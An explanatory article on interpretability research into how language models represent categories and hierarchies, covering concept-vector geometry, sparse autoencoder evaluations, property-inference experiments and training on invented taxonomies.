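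Such an "animal" vector must raise the scores of "dog" and "robin" equally, or it would also change which animal was likely. The increase in each word's score is proportional to its dot product with the animal vector, so

animal · dog = animal · robin

and therefore animal · (dog − robin) = 0. The difference between two animals is at right angles to the animal vector. By similar reasoning, so is the step from "animal" to "mammal". Mammals, birds, fish and reptiles become the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat faces, which for four corners is a tetrahedron.

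Choe and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds on the theory by treating a concept as everything on one side of a boundary, so that one concept can include another.

Meaningless categories show the same pattern, which makes it much less informative. A reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. These also formed polytopes with steps at right angles, as did animal categories when the output vectors were random numbers from an untrained model. Joy was at right angles to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

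High dimension explains part of this. The Gemma model that Choe and colleagues used has vectors of 2,048 numbers each, and random vectors of that size are nearly at right angles to one another. Polytopes also form easily in high dimensions. A random point in a plane can easily fall inside a triangle, but in 2,048 dimensions it will almost never fall inside the shape formed by a few other points, so each category gets its own corner of the polytope.

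Rescaling explains more. Before measuring angles, Choe and colleagues whitened the vectors, which pushes them towards right angles with one another. Suppose the vectors for "ladder", "Tuesday", "soup" and "robin" all have length 1 and are exactly at right angles. Take the first three words as a made-up category and let g be the average of their vectors. Then

g · ladder = 1/3 and g · g = 1/3

so g · (ladder − g) = 0. The step from the category to one of its members is at right angles to the category, although the category means nothing. (The reply adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2. The average is what the original theory requires.)

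### Where the hierarchy comes from

The reply shows that right angles are poor evidence of a hierarchy, but a hierarchy could still show up in other ways. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started with how often words appear together. They used the same table of co-occurrence, M, that Karkada and colleagues had used to explain word2vec, and found that its values fall off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve was

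M = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × steps)

By this formula, "bird" and "animal", which are one step apart, appear together about 80% more often than they would by chance. "Bird" and "fish", two steps apart, appear together about 18% more often, and "bird" and "tree", four steps apart, just over 1% more often.

Nava and Wyart proved that, in an idealised tree, this decline is enough to produce a hierarchy in word vectors. After a direction that all the words share, the strongest direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart then sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and found that the strongest directions in word2vec and in Gemma's output vectors matched the prediction much better than when they shuffled the words. This held with and without whitening.

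They also found that the step down from a category to one of its subcategories was nearly at right angles to the category, but not when they assigned the wrong parent. This second comparison is a weaker answer to the reply, because nonsense categories can pass it. In the example above, the cosine is 0 for "ladder", which belongs to the made-up category, and −0.5 for "robin", which doesn't. The match with the predicted directions is better evidence, since vectors that were all at right angles to each other would have no strongest direction separating plants from animals.

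The hierarchy in these vectors is real, but Nava and Wyart argue that it doesn't require a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Word statistics produce it whether or not the model later uses it.

### Looking for the model's own features

Probes and category vectors start with a category the researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders try to find categories in the model without specifying them first. They are based on the superposition hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has numbers in each vector, by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. For example, the vector for "penguin" might be the sum of directions for birds, cold places and swimming.

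A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns a model's vector, x, into a long list of activations, z, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by a stored direction, d, and adds up the results:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training makes the sum close to x while penalising total activation or limiting the number of active features. Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature most and describe what they have in common. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and later work applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

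These features are attractive but inconclusive evidence for natural abstractions. The autoencoder found features for law and DNA without being given those categories, and a feature that responds to legal language in many different passages looks more like a concept than a cluster of single words does. But a readable feature could come from the text or the autoencoder rather than from anything the model has learned to compute.

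### Readable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they replaced with random numbers. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict which words activated the feature.

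The random models often scored similarly to the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared. This suggests that the random models did well because an untrained network still gives "robin" the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "robin". A description such as "the word 'robin'" is then perfectly accurate and gets a high score.

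Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the two kinds of model. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if training had produced more abstract features. They conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find something real in trained models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real. They also cite earlier studies in which the scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones, and in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

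### Features that barely had to learn

Another way to test autoencoders is to restrict what they can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features each on Gemma 2 2B. Some versions kept the directions at their random starting values, some kept the encoder random, and some required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

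The constrained autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on several standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions predicted activations, and 0.69 against 0.72 on how well a probe could recognise a concept from a single feature. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

The closest results came mainly from the 0.8 limit, which still lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting point. A random direction in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 with that useful direction. Autoencoders whose directions couldn't move at all explained only 58% of the variation in the model's vectors, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder. Learning the directions improves reconstruction, but it barely changes the results of many tests that researchers use to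 judge concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each example. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of features per example, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when every direction was equally common, so the method can work under favourable conditions. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

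### Different runs and missing penguins

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data from different random starts learn partly different features. This is evidence against treating every feature as one of the model's own concepts, since the autoencoders should then have found the same ones. The different sets of features may still describe the same information. Features that reappear in many runs are better candidates for concepts.

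A broad feature can also fail to activate on cases that a narrower feature covers, which researchers call feature absorption. Suppose the model's vector for "penguin" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for birds and one for what is special about penguins. An autoencoder with a feature for each needs a total activation of 2 to reproduce the "penguin" vector. With a single feature that points at "penguin", it can reproduce the vector equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the combined feature, and the bird feature stays off for penguins.

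This could easily mislead a study of human-like concepts. If a bird feature responds to robins but not to penguins, it looks like evidence that the model treats robins as more typical birds than penguins, even if the model represents both as birds equally strongly. Researchers might recover the full category by combining the bird feature with narrower features, but they would then be deciding which features belong together.

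### How people and models extend a property

People use categories to make predictions about things they haven't observed. If someone learns that robins have sesamoid bones, they will expect sparrows to have them too, but will be much less sure about whales. People also apply facts about a whole category to its members. In 1998, the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds. He concluded that people may compare how similar two categories are instead of consulting a stored hierarchy.

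In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in much the same way. They told each model that one category was "daxable", an invented word, and asked whether another category was too, so the model couldn't answer from memorised facts about the property. Half of the 4,032 pairs were a category and one of its members, such as toys and dolls. In the other half, neither category belonged to the other, though some pairs were very similar, such as birds and bees.

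The models' answers fitted the categories 79–90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the question asked about a different invented property from the one in the premise, they correctly favoured "no" in 83–98% of cases. Like people, they were also more willing to extend a property to similar things. A model's preference for "yes" correlated with similarity at 0.59–0.68 when the similarity scores came from people's odd-one-out choices, and at 0.26–0.42 when they came from text. Part of the odd-one-out correlation must reflect category membership itself, because that measure represented "bird" by the average of its members, and most birds are close to that average.

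The comparison with people is incomplete because Sloman didn't ask about pairs such as birds and bats, which are similar but not related as category and member. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people may use membership to decide whether a property carries over, and similarity to decide how confident to be. Their models behaved roughly like this, but nobody has yet given people the same test.

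### Changing the category inside a model

Good answers don't show which internal vectors produced them. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues copied part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. For example, a model asked about birds and orchids should say "no". If the researchers copy in the part that represents "the second thing is a kind of the first" from a prompt about birds and robins, the answer should change to "yes", even though the words of the original prompt haven't changed.

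They didn't know in advance which directions to copy, so they trained a program to find them on 3,000 prompts and tested those directions on the other prompts. Training this program carries the same risk of memorisation as training a probe. As a control, they trained the program to make the model choose between the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". The program always did worse on this control than on the real task.

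The table gives the share of answers that matched the categories, with pairs chosen using the odd-one-out similarities. "Hard pairs" are dissimilar members of a category and similar non-members. The figures after copying come from the best location in each model.

| Model | No intervention | After copying, mixed pairs | After copying, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
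| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

On mixed pairs, the copied state controlled the answer about as reliably as the models normally answered. In Mistral and the larger Gemma, copying worked best in the middle layers, around the last token of the second category's name. The property being asked about comes later in the prompt, so the copied state probably isn't just a finished "yes" or "no". These results are much stronger evidence that the models use a representation than a cluster or a probe can provide.

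The drop on hard pairs shows that the directions don't represent membership alone. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled inside the models. But the score counts agreement with the correct categories, so some of the drop may simply come from the models misjudging many hard pairs even without any intervention. When the similarities came from text, the drop was only 3–5 percentage points, so its size depends heavily on how one defines a hard pair.

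The experiment changes a relation between two named categories rather than the category of a thing. A more direct test would take a sentence about an unfamiliar animal and shift the animal's vector towards birds. The model should then predict feathers, wings and eggs, but its predictions about the animal's colour or its owner's name should stay the same. A search for recent experiments found none that did this. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that some concepts are multi-dimensional, so shifting the vector along a single direction may not be enough.

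Korznikov and colleagues used a test that comes close to answering this question. They replaced some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still predicting that its people speak French. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72–0.74 on a measure of whether the edit made the intended change without causing others. Autoencoders with completely random directions scored 0.57–0.62. A successful edit therefore shows that the model uses the information being changed, but the features used to make the edit needn't be the units the model computes with.

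### Teaching a model an invented category

With real animals, it's hard to tell whether a model inferred a property or memorized it, because the training text may already state that sparrows have feathers. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight things, such as a "ruper", and a set of properties. The things formed a hierarchy of pairs within larger groups, but the text never named the groups. It only stated which thing had which property, and things in the same group had more properties in common. These sentences made up about 2–4% of the tokens in 5,000 steps of otherwise ordinary training.

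In the training text, one extra property appeared with only one member of a pair. After training, the models gave this property a higher probability for the other member than they gave to properties seen only with things in other groups. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. A clustering program also recovered the whole hierarchy from the internal vectors of OLMo 2 1B, and almost all of it from those of the much smaller Pythia 160M. It couldn't do so before the models were trained on text about the invented things.

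In this experiment, the clusters and the inferences appeared together, and both changed with the training text. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because the researchers changed the training data and not the vectors. The shared properties could have produced the clusters and the inferences separately, like the bird number and the feather number in the small network.

The invented things also exist only in the text, so the models can't have discovered their groups in the physical world. A language model will evidently learn and generalise from whatever categories its text implies. This makes the copying explanation of real word clusters more plausible, though the categories implied by text about real birds could still come from what birds are like.

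Larger models generalised less along the hierarchy when trained on the same data. The researchers compared Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They suggest that larger models have less need to compress facts into groups because they can memorise separate facts quickly. The larger Pythia models did memorise faster. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument that a mind with limited capacity tends to keep only a compact summary. It also suggests that a more capable model may be less likely to do so, at least for a few rare facts. However, eight tidy invented things are weak evidence about a word like "bird", which appears in many contexts in training data.

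Additional general training beforehand had the opposite effect from size and mostly strengthened the inferences. Sobotka and colleagues compare this with children, who generalise more systematically as their knowledge of categories grows. But the learned groups faded once the models stopped receiving sentences about them, and models that had learned one grouping learned a conflicting one less easily.

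When repeated examples in a prompt implied a different grouping, the models came to extend a new property according to that grouping instead of the one they had learned in training, without any retraining. The clusters learned in training may therefore guide a model's inferences only until the context supplies a better grouping.
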